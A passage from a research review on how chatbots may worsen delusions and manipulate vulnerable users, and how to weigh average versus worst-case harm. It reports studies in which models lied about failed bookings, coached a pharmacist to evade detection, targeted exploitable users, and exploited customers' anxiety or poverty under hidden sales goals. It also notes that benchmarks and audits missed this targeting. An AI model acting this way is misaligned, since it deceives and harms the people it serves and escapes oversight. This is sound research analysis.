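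The typical user had a 5% chance of writing a delusional message when nothing delusional had come before (α = −2.98). The chatbot's influence on the user, β₂, was 1.25, so one delusional message from the chatbot would initially raise that chance to about 15%. The user's influence on the chatbot was much stronger at first (5.68) but faded faster, with a half-life of about half a turn, compared with 0.8 turns for the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbots' influence on their own later messages lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns. Mehta and colleagues conclude that users caused the sharp rises in delusional content and chatbots kept it going.

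When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it fitted the data much worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom). The chatbot's messages therefore help to predict the user's next one, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages, but this is weaker evidence that they cause it. For example, a user who is becoming manic over the course of a night might send increasingly excited messages before any that are clearly delusional. If the chatbot responds to her excitement with something delusional and she then writes something delusional too, the mania could have produced her message anyway, even though the chatbot's came first. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

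The chatbot's influence also varied between users, with a standard deviation of 0.62 around the average of 1.25. A delusional message from the chatbot would multiply the odds of a delusional reply by about 1.9 for a user one standard deviation below the average and by about 6.5 for a user one standard deviation above it. These estimates come from 19 people, all of whom had delusions, so they don't show how the same messages would affect most users.

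### Experiments on flattery

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people prone to delusions to a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour in this way. The available substitutes are computer simulations and experiments with ordinary adults.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues with chatbots that either flattered or disagreed with them. More than 1,000 people took part in each of the last two. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme. However, the researchers did not select participants for delusional thinking, and a stronger political opinion is very different from a delusion. In the third experiment, some chatbots gave facts about the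 topic, while others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, whereas validation made people enjoy the conversation more. So these experiments don't show that a chatbot's agreement alone strengthens a belief.

In principle, a flattering chatbot could draw even a person who reasons perfectly into a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability over 100 rounds of conversation. If the chatbot is impartial, she almost never becomes convinced of something false. The more sycophantic it is, the more often she does. A chatbot that makes things up without flattering her also misleads her sometimes, but less often. Real users, however, usually have friends, doctors and other sources of information that could correct them, so on this account isolation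 would matter a great deal.

*Technological folie à deux* used a language model to play a user who worried that colleagues had left him out of a lunch. In the example conversation, the chatbot's agreement and the simulated user's suspicion reinforced each other. Such simulations show that a feedback loop is possible, but not how many people would enter one.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

The psychiatrists who treated the 26-year-old woman call her illness "AI-associated" because they don't know which came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. There are broadly three explanations, and they differ in what would have happened to the patient without a chatbot:

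| Explanation | Without the chatbot, the patient would have | As chatbot use spreads, first episodes of psychosis should |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause episodes | Stayed well | Become more common and remain so |
| Chatbots speed episodes up | Become ill later | Rise for a time and then return to the earlier rate, with patients falling ill younger |
| People who are already becoming ill turn to chatbots | Become ill at the same time | Stay as common as before |

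History gives some support to the third explanation. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have for decades believed that radio, television or the internet was sending them messages. Delusions draw on whatever technology is around, and the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any documented chatbot use fit this pattern. People who are becoming psychotic also often withdraw from others and sleep badly, which leaves more time for a chatbot. The same commentary accepts that a chatbot differs from earlier media because it is fluent and responsive, which means it can tell a particular user that her theory is brilliant.

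The evidence for the second explanation is the strongest of the three, though it is still weak. Bergson and colleagues classified most of their cases as amplification, and the chat logs contain many replies that a psychiatrist would consider harmful. The chatbot may also have made an episode longer or more severe without changing when it began. There are only a few possible cases of the first explanation. Pierre and colleagues' patient had no history of psychosis, but stimulants and lack of sleep can bring on psychosis without a chatbot.

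All three could be true of different patients. Stevie Chancellor, a researcher on the chat-log study, told Scientific American (*Truth, Romance and the Divine*) that AI can start a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. On that view, the harm depends on both the chatbot and the person's existing vulnerability.

Records with clearer timing would help separate the explanations, and UCSF and Stanford are studying patients' chat logs for this purpose. If a patient's messages were already delusional before the chatbot endorsed anything strange, the chatbot didn't start the delusions, though it may have made them worse. If the first strange claims came from the chatbot, it's more likely to have helped cause the delusions. But psychosis can develop slowly, so early signs might not appear in the messages.

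Researchers could also check whether first episodes have become more common, as the table suggests, but this takes a very large population. Suppose a region of 5 million people normally has 1,500 first episodes a year, and chatbots cause 50 more. Chance would usually shift the yearly count by about 39 in either direction, so the increase would be hard to notice. In a population of 60 million, the normal count would be 18,000, chance would shift it by about 134, and chatbots would add 600. That increase would stand out, but attributing it to chatbots would require other things that affect psychosis, such as drug use, to stay the same. A fall in cases after a company made its chatbot less sycophantic would be more specific evidence, particularly if it happened only among that company's users.

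### Evidence that chatbots help

Some chatbots reduce distress in people with a diagnosis or serious symptoms. In the Therabot trial, adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder improved significantly more with the chatbot than people on a waiting list did. Because the trial was randomised, its evidence for this group is much stronger than the case reports and chat logs. But the waiting-list group received no treatment, so the trial can't show that the chatbot was better than another form of support. It also excluded many of the people at greatest risk.

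The evidence that general-purpose chatbots help is less rigorous. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, about 80% of some 270 users had a positive attitude to the conversations, while 11% reported negative experiences, such as feeling misunderstood. Surveys like this probably miss people who stopped using chatbots early or became too ill to answer. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety when the suspected harm is flattery, because a man who believes that ChatGPT has helped him discover faster-than-light travel would probably rate it as very helpful.

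The evidence of benefit and the evidence of harm mostly concern different people using different products. Therabot's designers built it for treatment and tested it on screened adults, while most of the patients in the records and logs were using general-purpose chatbots without supervision. It is quite possible that a well-designed chatbot helps most depressed people and that a flattering one is dangerous for a few people with psychosis.

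### People with cognitive impairment

The best-known case involving cognitive impairment is a death that Reuters reported in August 2025. A 76-year-old New Jersey man, cognitively impaired by a stroke years earlier, had been exchanging romantic messages with a Meta chatbot that played a young woman. The chatbot assured him that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries a few days later. His family shared the messages with Reuters.

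The chatbot's role is clearer in this case than in the psychosis cases. People become psychotic without chatbots, but this man could not have set out to meet this woman if the chatbot had not invented her. He might still have fallen for a human fraudster. The case also doesn't show how many impaired users chatbots have misled, or how much his impairment contributed, since people with no impairment have fallen for romance scams.

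The following month, Reuters published a test it had run with the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding. They had chatbots write phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking on a harmful link, and sent them to 108 older volunteers. About 11% clicked, though with so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The test shows that chatbots can write emails that fool some older people. But it focused on age, and the results don't show whether volunteers with poorer memory were more likely to click, or whether younger people would have done better.

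One death and one small test are very little evidence about cognitively impaired users. They also do not clearly conflict with the Polish election experiment, in which AI persuaded older people less than younger ones, because believing that a chatbot is a real woman is different from changing one's mind about a candidate, and the Polish sample probably included few people with dementia.

Older people could be harder to persuade on average even if a few were much easier to persuade. Suppose a chatbot shifts the views of younger adults by 6 points, older adults with good memory by 4, and older adults with dementia by 20. If 5% of the older group have dementia, the group's average is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20, or 4.8 points. Researchers would correctly report that older people were persuaded less than younger adults, even though those with dementia were persuaded more than three times as much.

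## Do AI systems treat users differently once they disclose a vulnerability?

A chatbot might harm a person with dementia because she is easier to persuade, but it might also treat her worse once she mentions that she gets confused. Several experiments have found that language models treat users worse after some disclosures. Researchers or other language models wrote the users' messages in these experiments, so the results describe how the systems behave, not what happens to people.

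### Equally persuadable people, unequal conversations

Suppose all users are equally persuadable, so that plain information from a chatbot moves anyone's opinion by 1 point out of 100 and emotional pressure moves anyone's by 20. If the chatbot applies pressure only to the 2% who mention having nobody to talk to, and gives everyone else plain information, the average effect is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20, or 1.38 points, and the 2% account for 29% of it.

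Researchers can test this by comparing a chatbot's replies to people who disclose a vulnerability with its replies to people who don't. Showing lonely people and others the same message would not reveal a difference in treatment. In one respect, comparing replies is easier than measuring effects on people, because researchers can send a model a message, clear its memory, and send the message again with one sentence changed, without the first test affecting the second. The replies vary by chance, so researchers have to repeat this many times.

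### Training on users' ratings

A model can learn to treat some users worse without anyone intending it. Companies can collect ratings from their users for free, such as a thumbs up, and train a model to earn better ones. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of where this could lead. They started with a small Llama 3 model that mostly behaved safely and repeated these steps:

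1. The model replies to simulated users, whose opening messages another language model has written.
2. A language model that takes the user's point of view rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write replies like the best-rated sixteenth and less likely to write replies like the worst-rated sixteenth.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned to behave badly within a few rounds. It told users that it had booked their tickets when the booking system had failed. It also praised a pharmacist with a gambling problem for planning to sell medicine from her pharmacy, and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

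Many real people would not reward such replies when they ask for help with a problem, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users exploitable. These users gave high ratings when the model encouraged harmful behaviour. With each message, the model received a short profile of the user. The profiles of exploitable users implied that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied that the user made independent decisions. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behaved appropriately with the vast majority of users.

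The training rewards this because it gives the model a higher average rating than treating everyone alike. Let q be the probability that a user is exploitable, given everything the model has seen. If a harmful reply gains g rating points with exploitable users and loses l points with others, it raises the expected rating when

q × g > (1 − q) × l

If g and l are equal, q must be more than one half. When 2% of users are exploitable, a cue can raise q that far only if it is more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. The cues in the profiles were strong enough to do this. Real users' cues are probably weaker, which should make small groups harder to target, although a long conversation may reveal more than a profile does.

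Further tests, in which half of the users were exploitable, fit this account. When the researchers removed the profiles and made the opening messages hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish exploitable users from others if it had only one reply, but not if it had two. When the opening messages were identical, so that the model could tell users apart only by their later behaviour, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with others.

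The cue also doesn't need to relate to vulnerability. In one test, exploitable users differed from the rest only in preferring red to blue. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described people as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest this may be because a model is at first extra careful with someone it has been told is gullible. An auditor who checked only how a model treats recognised vulnerable groups could miss this targeting.

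### Why average scores miss it

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test adds remarks such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer to quiz questions. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored no differently from the original model. Nothing in the tests resembled the profile of a gullible patient, so more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

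Checking a random sample of real conversations would be better, but the harm could still be hard to find. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal problems, 2% of those are with exploitable users, and the chatbot behaves harmfully in every conversation in that 2%. Then 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 1,000, of all its conversations would be harmful. That would be 100,000 out of every 100 million, but a reviewer who read 500 at random would probably see none of them.

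To reduce the harmful behaviour, the researchers mixed standard safety examples into the training data, at one point making them three-quarters of it. This did little to change the behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on the public tests. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

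The experiment shows what training on ratings can do if exploitable users exist, but not how many real users would reward harmful replies. The researchers say that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking system that always fails, and argue that their conclusion requires only a small minority of users to be exploitable. They found similar problems in Google's Gemma 2 models, though they don't report repeating the 2% test on them. These models are all small and old by the standards of 2026, and companies have since had time to improve their training methods.

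### Assistants with a hidden sales goal

A company can also cause unequal treatment by giving an assistant a goal that customers can't see. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (November 2026) tested this with 15 language models and 540 everyday decisions, such as whether to take an airline's $150 voucher or a $420 refund.

The researchers first asked each model for advice 20 times without giving it a goal, and kept only the decisions on which it clearly favoured one option. They then made the other option the company's goal. For example, if a model recommended the refund on its own, the company instructed it to get the customer to take the voucher. Any rise in voucher recommendations would then be due to the instruction.

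Customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, in which the customer either disclosed a difficulty or stated the opposite. There were four kinds of difficulty and five sets of company instructions, including one with no goal. Each model wrote two replies to each message under each set of instructions, for 80 replies per decision and 619,600 in total.

Two other language models judged whether each reply exploited the customer's situation, meaning that it used what she had disclosed as a reason to take the company's option, decide immediately or stop asking other people. Simply sympathising with her did not count. Let e be the share of replies that did this. The researchers calculated

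targeting effect = (e with goal − e without goal, for customers who disclosed the difficulty) − (e with goal − e without goal, for customers who stated the opposite)

This is called a difference in differences. Suppose that 5% of replies to anxious customers exploit their anxiety when the model has no goal, and 30% do when it has one. Among calm customers, the share of replies that exploit their calmness rises from 4% to 20%. The goal raises exploitation by 25 percentage points for anxious customers and 16 for calm ones, so the targeting effect is 9 points. The first subtraction removes what the model would have done without the goal, and the second removes the general pushiness that the goal produces with all customers.

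The table shows the average effects, in percentage points, for the nine models whose weights anyone can download. It includes 95% confidence intervals for the plain goal.

| Customer discloses | Customer in the matched message | Effect of a plain goal | Effect when the model must also hide the goal | Effect when the model also gets points for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, unable to think straight | Calm, able to take time | +6.7 (5.2 to 8.2) | +0.4 | +11.6 |
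| Very little money | Money is not an issue | +10.4 (8.3 to 12.4) | +10.2 | +15.8 |
| Not understanding the subject | Knows the subject in some detail | −3.4 (−4.5 to −2.3) | −0.7 | −8.4 |
| Nobody to talk the decision through with | Has family and friends to ask | 0.0 (−1.0 to 1.0) | −2.0 | −0.4 |

In the last two rows, the negative effect means that the goal increased exploitation more among customers who said they were knowledgeable than among those who admitted they didn't understand something, perhaps because a model can also use claimed knowledge to exploit a customer ("since you know how this works, you don't need a second opinion"). It doesn't mean that the models were gentle with customers who admitted confusion. Similarly, the effect of zero means only that isolated and well-connected customers fared about equally. When models did exploit isolation, their most common tactic was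 to offer themselves as someone the customer could rely on.

The same issue affects the result for money. When the company's goal was to sell a costlier or faster option, disclosing poverty raised exploitation by only 5.7 points, possibly because "money is not an issue" also gives a salesperson a useful opening. When the goal was to get the user to skip some protection, such as a medical check, disclosing poverty raised it by 12.7 points. One model, instructed to get a waiter to stop a ten-day course of antibiotics on the fourth day, advised him to save his money and get back to work.

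The models also differed greatly. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newer ones, steered customers towards the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, whatever the instructions. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 88% of replies when given a plain goal, and its targeting effects were 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for lack of money. GPT-5.4-mini often followed the goal, but it exploited poverty less often than wealth. When told to sell a customer seat selection for $120, it advised her not to pay because money was tight.

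Treating people differently after a disclosure can therefore help them. An assistant that ignored a customer's poverty would have been less helpful than GPT-5.4-mini. The results also suggest that giving a model a goal does not inevitably lead to targeting, and that targeting does not disappear as models improve.

No customers took part in the study, so it measures attempts, not effects, and Akbulut and colleagues found that more attempts need not mean larger effects. There is some evidence that hidden goals can influence real people, though. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which advisers based on GPT-4o had a concealed objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. That result is for participants in general, not those in difficulty.

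The study also covers only single replies, in English, to invented customers. The two judges agreed only moderately on what counted as exploitation, though two people who checked 300 of the replies mostly supported the labels the judges agreed on.

An outsider who sees only the conversation would have trouble catching all of this. Jiang and colleagues trained programs to tell exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones. The best one was right 83% of the time when it saw both the customer's message and the reply, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed more exploitation when the customer had disclosed a real difficulty than when she had stated the opposite, possibly because comforting and pressuring sentences use many of the same words. The programs also did worse on a kind of difficulty missing from their training, so auditors may need to know in advance which vulnerabilities to look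 for.

### Warmer models and sad users

Some users may get worse answers even if nobody has given the model a goal or trained it on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had a model rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the warmer replies, then asked those models questions with known answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

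On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. When the researchers added a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, the gap grew to 11.9 points. Sadness therefore widened the gap by about 4.5 points, using the same kind of subtraction as Jiang and colleagues. Anger and happiness had no significant effect, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The warm models were also more likely than the originals to agree with a user's mistaken belief, especially if the user was sad.

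Warmth itself seems to be responsible. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a company relying on those tests would probably not notice the problem.

A sad person who asks a medical question and gets a wrong answer could be harmed, even though the model isn't trying to change what the user believes and so isn't manipulating them in the DeepMind sense. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may overstate the risk if people rarely combine an emotional disclosure with a factual question, and may understate it because the training conversations were less intimate than those on companion apps. They mention that a major AI provider had to reverse a change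 to its chatbot's personality because of sycophancy. This shows that such problems reach the public, but not whether sad users got worse answers than others.

### Can language models stand in for vulnerable users?

The studies of sales goals and warmth needed only one message from each user, and a real customer could plausibly write that money is tight. Delusions and dependence usually develop over many messages, so researchers who want to test for them increasingly use another language model to play the user.

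*Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses 30 simulated users based on 40 published sources about people who developed or reinforced delusions while using chatbots. The simulated users are 17 to 68 years old, and each has a reason for turning to a chatbot, such as grief or a lost job. Their distress increases in stages until there is a risk of self-harm or violence. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a similar test in which 30 simulated users talked to nine chatbots. Each user combines one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression or dependence on the chatbot, with one of six things a user might want from the conversation.

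No ethics board would let researchers expose a suicidal seventeen-year-old to nine chatbots to see which did the most harm. Researchers can run this test with simulated users without hurting anyone, and they can present exactly the same profile to every chatbot. They can also create as many users with a rare condition as they like, instead of having to recruit a few hundred members of a small group.

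However, the results depend on whether the simulated users behave like real ones. Akbulut and colleagues have some of the best evidence on this, because they counted manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy with both real and simulated participants:

| Model's instructions | Replies with manipulative tactics, real participants | Replies with manipulative tactics, simulated participants |
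|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal and orders to use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Hidden goal only | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The simulated conversations gave rates more than twice as high but put the two versions of the model in the right order. In both columns, the first version used the tactics roughly three times as often as the second. Tests with simulated users may therefore be reasonable for comparing models, even if they are a poor way to estimate how often a behavior occurs. Akbulut and colleagues think the higher rates probably reflect differences in how real and simulated participants interact with the model.

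*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured some of those differences in another setting, by having 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course without complaining. On a 0–100 scale of resemblance to real people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of real people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

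The lack of variety matters most for concentrated harm. If 100 simulated lonely users all behave like a typical lonely person, the test will miss a harm that would affect only two or three real users in 100. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) cites research in which tests with simulated users also obscured differences between demographic groups. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) adds that simulations can misrepresent marginalised groups, so a test could measure how chatbots respond to a stereotype.

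The people in the customer study were crowd workers playing a part, and nobody has made a comparable check for people with psychosis or dementia. *A clinically validated framework* states that its simulated users are approximations not calibrated against real patients. *DelusionEval* (2026) lists several earlier tests of how chatbots respond to delusions and notes that none used data from real chatbot conversations. In two of those tests, many or all of the models confirmed or reinforced the simulated users' delusions.

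Those two results are good evidence that the models fail to challenge some delusional messages, but much weaker evidence of how a real conversation would unfold. A simulated user instructed to become more delusional will tend to do so whatever the chatbot writes. A real person might argue, stop chatting or call a relative, or might get worse faster than the simulated user.

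## Should manipulation harm be judged by the average user or by the worst affected?

Regulators and companies need both standards, because each misses harms that the other catches. Averaging over all users captures small changes that add up across millions of people, such as a shift in votes. Looking at the worst affected captures severe harm to a few, such as when a chatbot sustains a user's delusion. Consumer and AI laws mix the two standards, while the manipulation thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern harm on a very large scale.

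### The tail-risk argument

The tail of a distribution is its extreme end, which here means the few users who come off worst. The case for paying special attention to them usually starts from a formula:

total harm = number of users × rate of harm × severity of each case

Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users talks 5% of them into wasting $10 each, and 1 in 10,000 into handing over $20,000 in savings. The first group, 5 million people, loses $50 million in total. The second group, 10,000 people, is 500 times smaller but loses $200 million, four times as much.

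This is a good reason to count rare harms, but it isn't yet an argument against averages. The average harm is the total harm divided by the number of users. Here it is $2.50 per user, and $2 of that comes from the lost savings. Persuasion experiments miss rare harms for other reasons: they measure changes in belief instead of losses, and their samples include few of the people who would lose the most. If researchers could measure the harm to every user, the average would be all that mattered to someone who thinks one person losing $20,000 is exactly as bad as 2,000 people losing $10 each.

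Most people would disagree, since losing $20,000 can make someone lose their home and hardly anyone notices losing $10. One response is to measure severity in well-being instead of dollars, so that the large loss counts for more, and then add up the harm as before.

One argument for judging by the worst affected is that small benefits to many people cannot be added together to outweigh a severe harm to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a man, Jones, trapped in a television station's transmitter room and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should free him at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as his. On this view, the mild enjoyment of millions of users could not justify a manipulative practice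 that drives one user to suicide.

Alastair Norcross had already argued against this kind of view in *Comparing Harms* (1997). He pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most of us prefer to arrive sooner. But drivers share a small risk fairly evenly and all gain something from faster roads, whereas Jones is already in the transmitter room. A chatbot that posed the same tiny risk to everyone would be like a higher speed limit. If nearly all the risk fell on people with a history of psychosis, and the company could tell who they were, their position would be closer to Jones's. How much the worst cases should count therefore depends partly on how unequally the risk is spread before anyone is harmed.

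### What the OpenAI and Anthropic rates measure

The most widely quoted figures about vulnerable users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which used automated detection to estimate what share of users and messages show certain signs. The last column below applies these rates to the 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), assuming the rates have not changed.

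| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People a week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1,350,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1,350,000 |

The same person can appear in more than one row. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also counts implicit ones. Researchers still rely on these estimates. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other mental health problems who turn to chatbots, cites the 0.15% figure.

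None of these is a rate of harm. A user who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan counts towards the 0.15% even if the reply persuades them to call a friend. Many people have such plans whether or not they use chatbots. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with a weekly rate among users worldwide, but it makes 0.15% unsurprising.

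Detection errors also matter a lot when the signs are this rare. Suppose 0.05% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, 0.04% correctly and 0.03% wrongly, so three out of every seven flags would be false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 0.06% instead, the estimate would rise to 0.10% without any change in users' mental health. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to screening for a rare disease. The detector also can't flag people who never mention their symptoms.

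Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* studied conversations instead of users. Researchers used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The models rated disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. About 0.076% of conversations, or 1 in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The Decoder reports rates of 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

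At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean 76,000 conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. But one person can have many conversations, so these figures don't count people, and they measure risk rather than actual harm. A severely vulnerable user may have received excellent help, and someone Claude misinformed may have checked the claim and rejected it.

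The same researchers also looked for signs of harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written for them to send. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They searched moderate cases as well as severe ones, so dividing 0.048 by the 0.076 for severe cases doesn't give the share of severe cases that led to harm. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and say so. That is a reasonable argument, but false positives could also inflate the rates. If the model wrongly flagged distorted beliefs in 1 conversation in 5,000, that would account for 0.02 of the 0.048 percentage points.

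These figures come closest to a rate of harm, but they don't show how severe the harm was or whether the user would have held the same belief without Claude. The same dispute about causes makes the psychiatric case reports hard to interpret.

The study also found that signs of both potential and actual distortion became more common as users' vulnerability increased. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. A company whose customers mostly write code could therefore report a low overall rate even if its chatbot handled personal conversations badly.

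### Expected shortfall

Banks have a standard way to describe a tail, which they use to estimate their average loss on the worst trading days. Expected shortfall is the average outcome among the worst-off fraction of cases. For harm to users, with q as the fraction,

ES(q) = average harm among the share q of users who are harmed most

Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users, and we measure well-being from 0 to 100. Chatbot A lowers everyone's well-being by 1 point. Chatbot B lowers it by 50 points for 20 people and doesn't affect the rest. The average loss is 1 point in both cases, but the expected shortfall is very different:

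| Share of users counted | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off 2% (20 people) | 1 | 50 |
| Worst-off 5% (50 people) | 1 | 20 |
| Worst-off 10% (100 people) | 1 | 10 |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is the ordinary average. In the 5% row, the 50 people harmed most by chatbot B include 20 who lose 50 points and 30 who lose nothing, so they lose 20 points on average. The measure depends on q, which someone has to choose. Chatbot B would seem one-fifth as harmful to a regulator who looked at the worst-off 10% as to one who looked at the worst-off 2%.

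Expected shortfall also gives absurd results if nothing else counts. Suppose chatbot C lowers everyone's well-being by 19 points. By the worst-off 5%, it is slightly better than chatbot B, with 19 points against 20, although it does 19 times as much harm in total. One compromise is to combine the two measures:

score = (1 − w) × average harm + w × ES(q)

With w = 0.1 and q = 5%, chatbot A scores 1, chatbot B scores 2.9 and chatbot C scores 19, which seems a sensible ranking. The weight w represents how much extra concern the worst affected deserve, which no experiment can settle.

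Researchers can't fill in such a table, because they never observe how much a chatbot harmed each person. Kallus's estimate for the worst-affected tenth of people was an expected shortfall, meaning the average of the individual effects within that group, and it depended on a correlation that nobody can measure. Small samples make estimation even harder, since the worst-affected 1% of 1,000 participants are only ten people.

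### The prevention paradox

Focusing on the worst affected often leads to focusing on vulnerable groups, but most of the severe harm may happen to people outside them. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this point about disease in the 1980s, noting that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk.

One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, the condition affected about 14 in every 1,000 babies of mothers aged 40 or over, compared with 0.7 in every 1,000 babies of mothers under 30. But the older mothers had only 1% of all babies and 13% of the cases, while mothers under 30 had 78% of babies and about half of the cases. Rose called one consequence of this pattern the prevention paradox: a measure that does a great deal of good for a population may offer very little to each person who takes part.

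Suppose 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users have a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm, and everyone else has a chance of 1 in 20,000. The high-risk group would have 1,000 cases and the others 4,950. A safeguard that worked perfectly, but only for the high-risk group, would prevent just 17% of the harm. In general, if a group's share of users is p and its members face R times the risk of other users, the group has more than half of the cases only when

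p × R > 1 − p

To account for half of the harm, a group of 1% of users would need 99 times the risk of other users, and a group of 5% would need 19 times. Nobody has measured this ratio for chatbots. Most of the Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened had taken psychiatric medication before, which might suggest that the ratio is large. But that study covered only mental health patients, so it would have missed people who had never needed psychiatric care.

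All 5,950 people in the example are seriously harmed, so Rose's argument is not a case for judging by the average, though it is sometimes taken as one. It undermines the assumption that companies can protect the worst affected by protecting recognised vulnerable groups.

Rose distinguished a high-risk strategy, which finds and helps the people most likely to fall ill, from a population strategy, which lowers everyone's risk a little. AI companies use both. Anthropic runs a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with helplines when it finds them. This barely affects other users, but it can help only the people it detects. Anthropic also trains its models to flatter everyone less, and it found that Claude Opus 4.7 was half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship advice.

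The population strategy has a drawback for users who were never at much risk. Anthropic trained its Haiku 4.5 model to push back more and found that users could experience this as excessive. In a test that made models continue older conversations, some of them sycophantic, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, compared with 10% for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back less. The extra disagreement might protect a few people from a delusion while mildly annoying many others, which is close to what Rose's paradox would predict.

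### Small shifts across a whole population

Some harms don't reduce any individual's well-being. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by fewer than 12,000 votes out of about 5 million. Suppose half of the voters in such a state use the same chatbot, and it moves 1 in 200 of them from one candidate to the other. Those 12,500 switches change the gap between the candidates by 25,000 votes, which could decide the election. None of these voters is noticeably worse off, so the expected shortfall in well-being is zero for any q.

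Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that harm that is minor for each person may be large for society, which is why they measured fairly trivial changes in their manipulation experiments.

This is the best argument for keeping the average, which persuasion experiments also measure well. But the argument applies only if the influence runs mostly in one direction, because the effects of rival chatbots pushing voters in opposite directions could largely cancel out. Winning votes with accurate information also isn't manipulation, and many people would consider it good for an election. Persuasion experiments also report their results in rating-scale points, which have no simple conversion into votes.

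### Lost benefits

People who judge a product only by its worst outcomes ignore what everyone else would lose without it. In the dispute over teenagers and ChatGPT, for example, each side relies on a different standard.

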